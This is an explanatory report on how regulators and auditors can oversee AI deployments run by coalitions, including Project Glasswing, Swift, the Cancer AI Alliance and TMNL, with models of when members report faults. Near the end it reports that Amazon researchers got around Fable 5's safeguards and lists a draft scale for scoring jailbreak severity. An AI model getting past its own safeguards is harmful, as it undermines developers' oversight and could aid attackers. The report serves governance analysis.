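# Oversight of AI Deployments Run by Coalitions or Industry Consortia

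## What a jointly run AI deployment is

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave roughly fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations used the model to find weaknesses in their own and open-source code before attackers did.

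A jointly run AI deployment is the use of an AI system in which two or more independent organisations share decisions about its access, operation or rules. Access means who may use the system. Operation covers what the system works on, whose computers it runs on and who monitors it. Rules cover what users may do with the system and what happens if they break those rules. Sharing one of these decisions is enough, and the shares need not be equal. Glasswing, for example, is a lopsided case. The organisations form a coalition, whatever its legal form, and each of them is a member. Often one member, or an office the members set up together, deals with outsiders on the coalition's behalf and is called the coordinator.

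An overseer is a person or body outside the coalition that can demand information, judge conduct or impose consequences, such as a regulator, a legislator, an auditor, a court or sometimes a journalist. When one company builds and runs an AI system alone, an overseer knows whom to ask for information, but with a coalition that is harder to know. Glasswing's participants could reach Anthropic's model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all three partners in the programme, so even the question of who holds a given session's records could have more than one answer.

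### Three forms

Coalitions differ most in who owns the system and who makes decisions about it. When one developer leads, it owns the system and chooses its partners. Anthropic trained the Glasswing model, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and decided who could join. When it added about 150 organisations in June 2026, each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners mostly make operational decisions, choosing what to scan and how much to tell one another.

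A joint venture is a separate company owned by two or more members, who are sometimes also its users. One example is Swift, a cooperative under Belgian law that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other institutions. Under Swift's formula, institutions in countries that use the network more get more shares and more say over its 25-member board. Shareholders in each of the six countries with the most shares may propose two directors, those in each of the next ten may propose one, and the remaining countries have three seats between them. Users don't have to be shareholders, so some banks depend on the network without a vote in it. In October 2024, Swift (2024) announced an AI service, available from January 2025, that flags suspicious payments in real time using pseudonymised data from billions of transactions a year.

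Truveta, an American health data company, began with fourteen health systems, which according to the American Hospital Association (2021) were to govern it. By May 2026 it had thirty members. According to Truveta (2026), a separate company, Knit Health, uses Truveta's records of more than 130 million patients to train a model of how clinicians make decisions. An overseer who looked only at Truveta, which the hospitals own, would miss the company that has the model.

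The owners and users of a deployment can also be different parties. Anthropic set up a joint venture with investment firms in 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as a direct pipeline into the portfolios of some of the world's largest private equity firms. The intended users are companies the co-owners have invested in, so the co-owners have an interest in the deployment that differs somewhat from a user's.

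A contractual consortium needs no common company. The members stay separate, keep their own assets and agree on how to work together, usually with a coordinator. The Cancer AI Alliance comes close to this pattern. It links four American cancer centres, and one of them, Fred Hutch, acts as coordinating centre, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024) records. Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects on the alliance's platform. One of them aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would gain from early radiation, and it runs as follows:

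1. Researchers at Fred Hutch settle on the structure of a model using their own patients' data.
2. They send the model, without the data, to the other participating centres.
3. Each centre trains it on about 70 per cent of its own de-identified records and returns the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.
4. The alliance merges the results in a central location and sends the updated model back for more training.
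5. Once the model predicts well on records it has already met, the centres test it on the 30 per cent it has not.

This method, federated learning, keeps each centre's patient records behind its own firewall, and no single centre makes the finished model. If the model gives a wrong result for a patient, the cause may be in one centre's records or in how the centres' contributions were merged, and an overseer who inspected only one centre might never find it.

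Membership of a consortium can also be unclear. Dana-Farber, one of the four centres, calls the alliance a collaboration of cancer centres and technology industry leaders, but names only the cancer centres as members. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other organisations provide money and technical support. A firm is a member if it has a say in access, operation or rules, not if it only provides support.

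| Form | Who owns the system | Who decides | Whom an overseer would ask first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition led by one developer | The developer | The developer on access and rules; partners on their own use | The developer | Project Glasswing |
| Joint venture whose users own it | The venture | A board that the shareholders elect | The venture | Swift's fraud detection |
| Contractual consortium | Depends on the agreement; members keep their own data | The members, by agreement | The coordinator | Cancer AI Alliance |

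### Cases at the edge

Many organisations use the same AI model without running anything jointly. A customer who accepts the seller's terms has no part in writing them. For example, Anthropic offers approved security professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, the evidence applicants must provide, the activities that no tier permits and, for the two higher tiers, a cap on the number of users. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". An approved company chooses which of its staff get access, but that choice covers only its own use of the models.

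In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest tier of this scheme, so on paper a Glasswing partner now looks much like a customer. Anthropic reviews every applicant for that tier in collaboration with the US government, so if anyone shares its decision about who gets in, it is probably the government and not the other partners. Glasswing was run most jointly in its first months, when the partners were working out common practice on a model that almost nobody else had. Which decisions the partners still share, if any, matters more than whether Glasswing still counts as jointly run.

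A system run by a parent company and its subsidiary is not jointly run, because the two are legally separate but not independent of each other. The OpenAI Deployment Company is a borderline case. It places engineers inside client firms to build AI systems into their work, and it has raised more than $4 billion, with backing from TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. But The Paypers reports that OpenAI owns the majority of the company and controls it. Outside investment alone does not make the deployment joint, but a contract that let the investors block changes to the access rules would. An overseer cannot tell from the shareholdings whether such a contract exists.

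Some joint bodies do not deploy AI themselves. The best example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by membership fees from the large AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards for the safety and security of the most advanced models, to advance the science behind them, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum concentrates on grave risks to the public, such as biological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Representatives of the member firms sit on its board, and it does not lobby. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale and has a record of commitment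 to safety.

The Forum has no system that its members could share access to or run together, so it is not a coalition in the sense used for deployments, but it may still influence one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and were also among Glasswing's launch partners, so a practice they agree on in one group can easily become a rule in the other. An overseer who finds the same clause in several firms' terms may want to know where it was drafted.

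### What it means to hold a coalition to account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is much easier to check than the common one, which covers almost any good behaviour by the powerful. The duty and the consequences can both be informal, so bad publicity counts as a consequence, as does a fine. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to act.

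Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, separates being held to account from volunteering information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also notes the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view that the only sanction belonging to accountability is the one for failing to answer or answering badly. If a regulator can fine a coalition for hiding an incident but cannot punish the incident itself, it has all the sanction that Lindberg thinks accountability requires. Bovens's definition is loose enough to cover both this regulator and one with wider powers, so it is more useful for comparing overseers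 of very different strength.

Publishing information does not pass Bovens's test, though he considers such transparency necessary for accountability. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and in an update the following month it counted more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that it and its partners had found. Journalists can use that figure and may press for more, but Anthropic addressed the account to the general public, and its promise gave no reader the right to a further answer.

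Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and the hardest part of applying the scheme to a coalition is identifying the actor. Even within one public agency, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. With a coalition, the forum can likewise make the joint body, the coordinator or any one member answer for the whole, or make every member answer for its own part.

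### Members watching members

Members of a coalition also monitor one another, and they may do it well, since they know the system and suffer when it fails. Bovens recognizes this as mutual accountability between bodies of equal standing. It differs from outside oversight because members ask the questions that matter to them, and people harmed by the system have no say in the process.

Swift is subject to both internal and external control. Its shareholders elect the directors for three-year terms and can decline to re-elect them. The central banks of the G-10, a group of large economies, have overseen Swift together since 1998, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. Swift is not a payment system, so they do not regulate it as one, but they oversee it because so many payment systems rely on it. According to Swift, the overseers need timely access to all the information they consider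 relevant, and typically draw on board papers, security audit reports and incident reports. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* describes how they divide the work: a technical group does the fieldwork, a second group sets strategy and makes decisions, and a third carries the conclusions to Swift's board and management.

Most of Bovens's elements are present, but consequences are weak. The overseers rely mainly on what Swift calls moral suasion, which means they make recommendations and trust Swift to follow them. Oddly, this leaves the members with a stronger sanction than the outside overseers. Bovens uses the term diagonal accountability for forums that have little power to compel but report to someone who does. Whether the central banks fit this category depends on what they could do if Swift refused a recommendation, which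 it has strong reasons not to do because its customers are banks.

An overseer also has to be actually outside the group it oversees. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), by a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that a company should not appoint the body that oversees it. Meta chose many of that board's first members, though the board now recruits its own, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The board can impose real consequences because its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, though its wider recommendations do not. But whether it is really outside Meta is open to doubt. A review committee that a coalition's members appoint and pay for would raise the same doubt, so it is safer to treat it as part of the members' own control until it has shown otherwise.

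An overseer of a coalition has to consider early on whether shared control will make the work harder or easier. The first practical task is to find out which organisation controls each decision and which ones are legally responsible. The overseer then has to get incidents and findings reported, check the coalition's claims from outside, and examine its rules for membership, access and stopping the system. Someone must also decide whether an existing agency or a new body, such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, will supervise the coalition, and keep the cooperation within competition law. If the system causes harm, liability and penalties have to be assigned, and the members will probably disagree about who should bear them.

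## Why shared control may weaken or strengthen outside oversight

Sceptics think shared control weakens outside oversight because each member can blame the others, while defenders think it strengthens oversight because more people might give the overseer information. Neither side has much direct evidence from AI, so it helps to check which of each argument's assumptions hold for a given coalition.

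### The case that it weakens oversight

The sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. Several organisations contribute to what the system does, and none of them controls all of it.
2. Each member sees little beyond its own part.
3. When the members act as a group, outsiders can't tell who decided what, so the members can pass the blame around.
4. A member that speaks up pays for it alone, while every member benefits.

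If all four are true, an overseer will learn less from a coalition than from a single firm running the same system.

The first premise extends the problem of many hands from public agencies to whole coalitions. Thompson (1980) examined what the problem means for the moral responsibility of individual officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited that work for machine learning. Nissenbaum had listed three other barriers to accountability: developers excuse bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. A coalition member can combine several of these excuses, for instance by saying that all models make mistakes and that this one belongs to somebody else.

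*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how, even inside one organisation, teams and levels of management can share a responsibility until nobody is answerable for the outcome. But a firm has a chief executive who can order everyone to hand over their records, and a coalition may have nobody with that power. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, study AI systems that several companies supply in parts, and find that typically no one actor controls the whole chain. They add that some actors matter far more than others, such as the firm that set the chain up or the one whose service the rest can't do without. In Project Glasswing, that actor is plainly Anthropic. The idea that nobody is in control is much more convincing for a consortium like the Cancer AI Alliance, where no single centre makes the finished model.

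Thompson proposed asking what each official caused and what each chose, then testing their excuses against the answers. He rejected both making the person at the top answer for everything and spreading responsibility over the whole group, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility for AI in a similar way, according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This approach seems right for overseers and courts only if somebody can establish those facts, and the members themselves may not know them.

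Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The developer doesn't know how customers use the model, and the customers don't know how the developer trained it. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user types anything. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions but see only its own. If the model then treats some group unfairly, every organisation could truthfully report that its own instructions look harmless. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that some risks arise only when the parts interact. Before the system is in use, there may therefore be nothing for any one member to find.

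This research is about supply chains, however, where firms may never have heard of one another. Members of a coalition have agreed to work together, and often had to meet conditions to join. Cobbe and colleagues suggest widening the horizon by having AI providers find out who their customers are and what they intend to do, which a selective coalition already does to some extent. Its members can probably see further than firms in an ordinary supply chain, but less far than the departments of one firm. It is unclear how much further, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented little about the actual relationships between organisations in these chains.

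There is better evidence that people pass responsibility along. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged possible harms, but almost always thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with them. One had built a translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source, and he thought whichever client deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased output. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment for a customer whose pipes become gun barrels, and couldn't see how to prevent harm "because I didn't make the gun". Companies also pass responsibility along. Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that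 OpenAI disavowed accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, saying that a subcontractor employed them.

The interviews show what engineers think their job is, but not how a company responds to a regulator. An engineer who thinks bias is the client's problem may still answer questions about it honestly.

### A shared database of terrorist content

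The closest precedent for a coalition that hides its members' decisions comes from social media. In late 2016, platforms announced that they would share a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, later took over running it. When one member identifies a terrorist video, it adds the hash to the database, and the other members can check new uploads against it and block copies.

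*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) argued that this arrangement worsened an existing lack of accountability. Nobody outside the consortium knew what was in the database or which member had added a given item, and no independent body could audit it. If one platform mistook a news report for propaganda, others were likely to remove it too, and the poster would struggle to find out which platform had made the mistake. Members didn't have to delete everything that matched, but small platforms rarely had the staff to check. After the Christchurch massacre in 2019, the members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but outsiders could not tell whether these included legitimate news footage. The forum's first transparency report was about 1,500 words long and revealed very little new information.

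Douek's best evidence comes from a different joint effort. In 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter took down Chinese accounts that were trying to discredit protesters in Hong Kong, and said they had shared information to do so. Only Twitter released its data. Researchers soon found innocent accounts among those it had removed, and Twitter took most of the criticism even though it had published more than the others. A member that saw this would have a reason to withhold its own data.

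Platforms do sometimes act on their own when they have something to gain. When a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk, Facebook left it up and faced sustained criticism, while YouTube took it down and got the credit. Douek also sees benefits in cooperation, and the law review site Jotwell describes the essay as an account of a difficult trade-off between centralised and distributed moderation. She objects to cooperation without independent oversight, and Facebook had already announced plans to make the forum an independent body when she wrote. The forum's case shows that a coalition can hide who decided what, but the members could have prevented this by recording who added each hash and letting an auditor see the list.

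### Silence as a volunteer's dilemma

Twitter's experience fits a model from game theory. Suppose every member of a coalition knows that the coalition's AI system has a dangerous fault. Each member wants the overseer to know, since the fault may hurt them all later, but one report is enough, and each would prefer that another member make it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed this kind of game and connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described among bystanders in 1968.

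Let c be the harm to a member from reporting, such as legal fees, bad press and the anger of its partners. Let b be the harm to each member if nobody reports, with b larger than c. The N members decide at the same time without consulting one another, and each reports with the same probability p.

In equilibrium no member can do better by changing its own behaviour. If reporting were clearly the better choice, everyone would report, and then each member would rather leave it to the others. If silence were clearly better, nobody would report, and then each would rather speak up. So p has to settle where the two choices cost the same. A member that reports loses c for certain. A member that stays silent loses b only if the other N − 1 members are silent too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Therefore:

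c = b(1 − p)^(N−1)

1 − p = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody reports if all N members stay silent, and the probability of that is:

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting harms a member a fifth as much as silence from every member would, c/b is 0.2. With two members, each reports with probability 80 per cent, and the chance that neither reports is 4 per cent. The chance that no one reports rises to about 17 per cent with twelve members and 19 per cent with fifty. It never exceeds c/b, or 20 per cent, so most of the increase comes with the first dozen members. A single firm with the same c and b always reports, because c is less than b. If the other members can punish whoever reports, and this raises c to half of b, the chance that none of twelve members reports rises to 47 per cent.

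These figures assume that b stays the same for each member however many join, which is reasonable for a fault that threatens every member's own computers but wrong for a fixed loss that the members would split, such as a single damages claim. If the total loss is five times the cost of reporting, the chance of silence is 16 per cent with two members, 46 per cent with three and 74 per cent with four. With five or more, no member's share exceeds the cost of reporting, so nobody reports. The way members divide their losses can therefore matter more than the number of members.

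Laboratory groups do better than the theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once for money. Everyone in a group got 10 euros if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. For groups of 15, the theory predicts roughly an even chance of a volunteer at the lower cost and about one chance in five at the higher. All twelve groups of 15 had a volunteer, and so did the four larger groups, two of which had about 100 people. Groups of three often failed. A third of them had no volunteer at the lower cost, and more than half had none at the higher.

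Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. They explain this by "noise", meaning that people don't respond perfectly to their incentives, so somebody in a large group is likely to step forward anyway. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gets a similar result from people's dislike of unknown odds, with the probability of at least one volunteer rising to 1 in larger groups.

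A field experiment comes closer to the position of firms under a regulator. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments, and then asked for a volunteer from each team to do a second batch. If anyone agreed, the whole team got a bonus. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who expected others to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, perhaps because they didn't want to look selfish to themselves or their employer. But workers whose bonus depended only on their own choice volunteered more often than those in teams. If the same holds for coalitions, sharing a responsibility would make each member somewhat less likely to act on it, but adding more members would make little further difference.

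Laboratory results with a bonus of 90 cents are weak evidence of how a company would treat a report that might lose it a contract. Companies also have lawyers who review such decisions, so they probably make fewer of the random choices that help large groups find a volunteer in the laboratory. Coalition members can also wait to see what the others do. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, but two thirds of those did so only at the last moment. An overseer of a coalition might therefore see late reports more often than missing ones.

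Besides the equilibrium in which everyone gambles, the game has N others in which exactly one member reports and the rest rely on it. Strangers in a laboratory have no way to agree on who that should be, but a coalition can solve this problem by naming a coordinator in its founding agreement. The overseer then faces much the same situation as with a single firm, provided that the coordinator hears about faults and reports them.

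### The case that it strengthens oversight

Defenders of shared control doubt that a single firm would report faults as reliably as a coalition. A firm that runs a system alone can keep a fault to itself, and nobody outside knows enough to contradict it. In a coalition, several organisations see the system at work, and each has its own staff and its own reasons to report a fault.

A consortium can be very likely to report a fault even if each member is unlikely to. If each of N members reports a fault with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10 per cent for a single firm, 72 per cent for twelve members and 99.5 per cent for fifty.

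The argument that more members make a report more likely assumes that members decide independently whether to report, and they may not. Suppose there is an even chance that the coalition's confidentiality clause covers reports to regulators. If it does, no member reports. If it doesn't, each reports with probability 0.2, so a member's overall chance of reporting is still 0.1. The chance of at least one report is then 47 per cent with twelve members, and it can't exceed 50 per cent however many members there are. Shared lawyers, or a shared monitoring tool that misses the fault, would have the same effect. In many coalitions, each member also sees only its own use of the model, so it can't report problems that arise elsewhere.

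Defenders add that rivals have a motive to expose one another. YouTube's response to the Pelosi video supports this claim, but the case of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones is evidence against it. Platforms had tolerated Jones for years, but after Apple removed his material, the others quickly did the same. Mark Zuckerberg made Facebook's decision after hearing about Apple's. Douek thinks it unlikely that the platforms all reached the same conclusion independently. Rivals seem to compete when the public will reward one of them for standing out, but they seem to act together if a decision is sure to make enemies.

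Members of an AI coalition may also depend on the firm they would have to expose. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a customer usually needs a large provider more than the provider needs any one customer, and that providers' contracts reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. A partner that embarrasses the developer could lose access to a model its competitors still have. Dependence doesn't always silence partners, though. Amazon, a Glasswing partner, took a warning to the government even though Glasswing has confidentiality terms.

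Shared control can also help an overseer by giving it a single coordinator to question. People harmed by the system might benefit even more. Douek suggests that platforms that share a database should also share an appeals process, so that someone who gets an item removed from the database doesn't have to appeal again on every platform. Small members that could never afford their own appeals process would then have one. But a coordinator may know less than the members and make it harder for the overseer to reach them, and a joint body can look more trustworthy than it is. Yahoo and Google helped set up the Global Network Initiative in 2008, after scandals over their conduct in China, and it audited its members' respect for privacy and free expression. Those audits failed to reveal how much user data many members were passing to the US government, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013.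 The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned.

Pooled money is probably the least controversial benefit. YouTube spent more than $100 million on software to detect copyright violations, which no small company could match. JustPaste.it, a file-sharing site run by one young man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State propagandists, and its owner couldn't moderate posts in Arabic. One option was to remove everything in Arabic, but by joining the forum he could use its database to remove only the propaganda. A coalition could likewise pay for safety tests that its smaller members could never run, though better tests help an overseer only if it sees the results. Sharing a tool also means that its mistakes affect many users at once. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that lists images of child abuse, wrongly added the cover of a rock album to its list.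 Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could not edit any page on Wikipedia.

A coalition can also separate jobs that conflict. *What's my role?* (2024) reports that Thompson proposed adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. A firm that builds a model, tests it and decides whether the results are bad enough to report has a conflict of interest, and a coalition could give the testing to a member with nothing to gain from the launch. This involves more organisations, so it helps only if the agreement makes clear which one does which job.

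### Telling which model applies

Both calculations multiply together each member's chance of staying silent. In the volunteer's dilemma, each member becomes less likely to report as others join, because it can rely on them to do so, whereas an independent witness is equally likely to report however many others there are.

| Members | Volunteer's dilemma: chance that a given member reports | Volunteer's dilemma: chance that nobody reports | Independent witnesses: chance that nobody reports |
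|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 81% |
| 12 | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% | 0.5% |

The volunteer's dilemma model assumes a cost ratio of 0.2, and the independent-witness model assumes that each member reports with probability 0.1. With twelve members, the volunteer's dilemma gives a lower chance that everyone stays silent, even though it is the more pessimistic model. Much of the disagreement is about what a single firm would do on its own. Adding partners can only make reporting less likely if the developer would reliably report its own faults, and can only make it more likely if the developer would usually hide them. An overseer should therefore start with the developer's record of reporting faults in systems it ran alone.

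An overseer can next check the coalition's contracts for who can cut off a member's access and on what grounds, whether confidentiality covers reports to a regulator, and how the members would split a loss. The overseer can also ask whether members keep their own logs and take their own legal advice. Members that rely on the developer for both provide little independent evidence, even if there are many of them.

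Duplicate reports are another clue. With the numbers in the table, an incident that reaches the overseer in the volunteer's dilemma draws about two reports on average, whether the coalition has twelve members or fifty. With independent witnesses, the average rises from 1.7 reports in a coalition of twelve to 5 in a coalition of fifty. An overseer of a large coalition that keeps hearing about each incident from only one or two members has some reason to think that the others are leaving it to them. In a coalition of twelve, the averages are too close to tell the two models apart. A joint statement from all the members should count as one report. The test also can't detect incidents that nobody reported, which an overseer can find only through its own investigations.

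## Working out who controls what

An overseer can find out who runs a deployment by making a decision map, a table of which organisation can make each important decision about the system. A good start is to list who trains or changes the model, who hosts it, who admits members, who sets the permitted uses, who monitors its use, who can stop the system and who decides what to publish.

One name in each row isn't enough, because some organisations can decide alone while others can only block a decision or give advice. A decision is shared if a second organisation can make it or block it. Consultation doesn't count, because whoever asked for the advice can ignore it.

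Contracts and access terms show who has the right to decide. Ownership and funding show who could put pressure on the decision-maker, and logs show who actually acted, for instance by adding a user or cutting off an account. These sources can conflict. If a contract gives members a vote on newcomers but the logs show one firm adding accounts without a vote, the overseer should record both facts, because the firm controls admission in practice and the other members may have a claim against it.

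An overseer with no legal powers has to start with announcements and published terms, so many entries in its map of who controls what will be guesses. It helps to label them as such and note which document would settle each one. The map also needs a date because control can shift quickly, as it did at least twice in the first six months of Project Glasswing.

### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

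Glasswing began on April 7, 2026 with eleven named partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this an "initiative", and the launch announcement mentions no joint board, vote or common budget.

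Glasswing's partners got free use of the model from Anthropic and were then to become its paying customers, whereas members of a consortium often pay into a common fund. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits came to about $2 million per organisation, if the first fifty or so shared them equally. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation.

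The 150 or so organisations Anthropic added on June 2 came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic said it expanded the program after several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. This is good evidence that it consulted them, but nothing in the announcement suggests that an existing partner could veto a new one.

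Ten days later the US government, an outsider to the programme, showed that it could stop part of it. On June 9 Anthropic had released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The order did not affect its other models, so the partners presumably kept the older Mythos Preview.

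The government also had a say in which organisations regained access. On June 26 it approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the export controls four days later. Even then, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining American and foreign partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

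On October 6, Anthropic assigned Glasswing's members to Specialized Access, a tier of its Cyber Verification Program that allows each organisation up to 25 approved users and is meant for teams that run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids or interbank transfers. Anthropic tells applicants that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June operate critical infrastructure, so some may have kept a level of access through their membership that a similar newcomer would not get. An overseer should ask whether Anthropic and the government reviewed each member again before members moved to this tier.

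| Decision | Who decided at the April launch | What had changed by October |
|---|---|---|
| Trains or changes the model | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Hosts it | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, depending on how the member connected | Same hosts, but with tight limits on Amazon's Bedrock service |
| Admits members | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government helping to review applicants |
| Sets permitted uses | Anthropic; each member chose its own targets | Anthropic, through published tiers |
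| Watches use | Probably Anthropic, and each member for its own staff | Anthropic, which by default requires members to let it retain data |
| Can stop it | Anthropic for everyone; each member for itself | The US government had also stopped one model |
| Decides what is published | Anthropic for the programme; each member for its own findings, within confidentiality terms | No announced change |

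At launch, Anthropic controlled every row in the table except hosting. Partners shared control of some rows, but only over their own use. They had no evident say over one another's access or over the model itself. Critics of selective access have a point when they call it a new kind of power. As Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) puts it, AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

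Where a model is hosted affects who can monitor its use. The October rules require by default that people be able to review whatever Anthropic's automated safety checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that it has exempted from data retention. Anthropic may have no record of what those users asked the model to do. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An overseer investigating a suspicious session could therefore need records from Anthropic, a cloud company or the member, and should find out which of them has the records before sending a request.

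The best evidence of shared rule-making comes from the aftermath of the June order. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop, a security news site, likewise traces the export controls to the Trump administration's alarm at Amazon's report. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and then began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

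- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how it responds, with immediate countermeasures for the worst cases. The partners will have a real say in when Anthropic tightens its safeguards if they can withhold agreement until the scale is changed, but they are only advisers if Anthropic can publish whatever version it likes. An overseer could ask for the drafting history to see which is the case.

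"Consortium" is mostly the wrong word for Glasswing. It fits the work on jailbreaks and perhaps the exchange of good practice between partners, but for admission, monitoring and stopping, Glasswing was a programme that one company ran for invited users. Anthropic seems to have recognised the difference, since its launch announcement suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the ideal home for such work. An overseer who took Glasswing for a consortium might spend weeks looking for a founding agreement and a governing board, when the people to question were at Anthropic, the three cloud companies and, from June, the US Department of Commerce.

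### A company owned by its users

Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) was much closer to a company that its users ran together. Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) decided to create it in 2020 after a six-month trial. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. *TMNL 101*, published by Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, lists TMNL as a private limited company, TMNL B.V.

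The banks wanted TMNL because criminals often spread money across several banks, so that no single bank sees anything odd. TMNL was to search the banks' combined payments for patterns that none of them could find alone. What happened next is described in ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, from an association of anti-money-laundering specialists:

1. TMNL sends an alert to the banks concerned.
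2. Each bank reviews the alert privately, without consulting the others.
3. Each bank decides for itself whether to report the matter to the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the public body that receives such reports.
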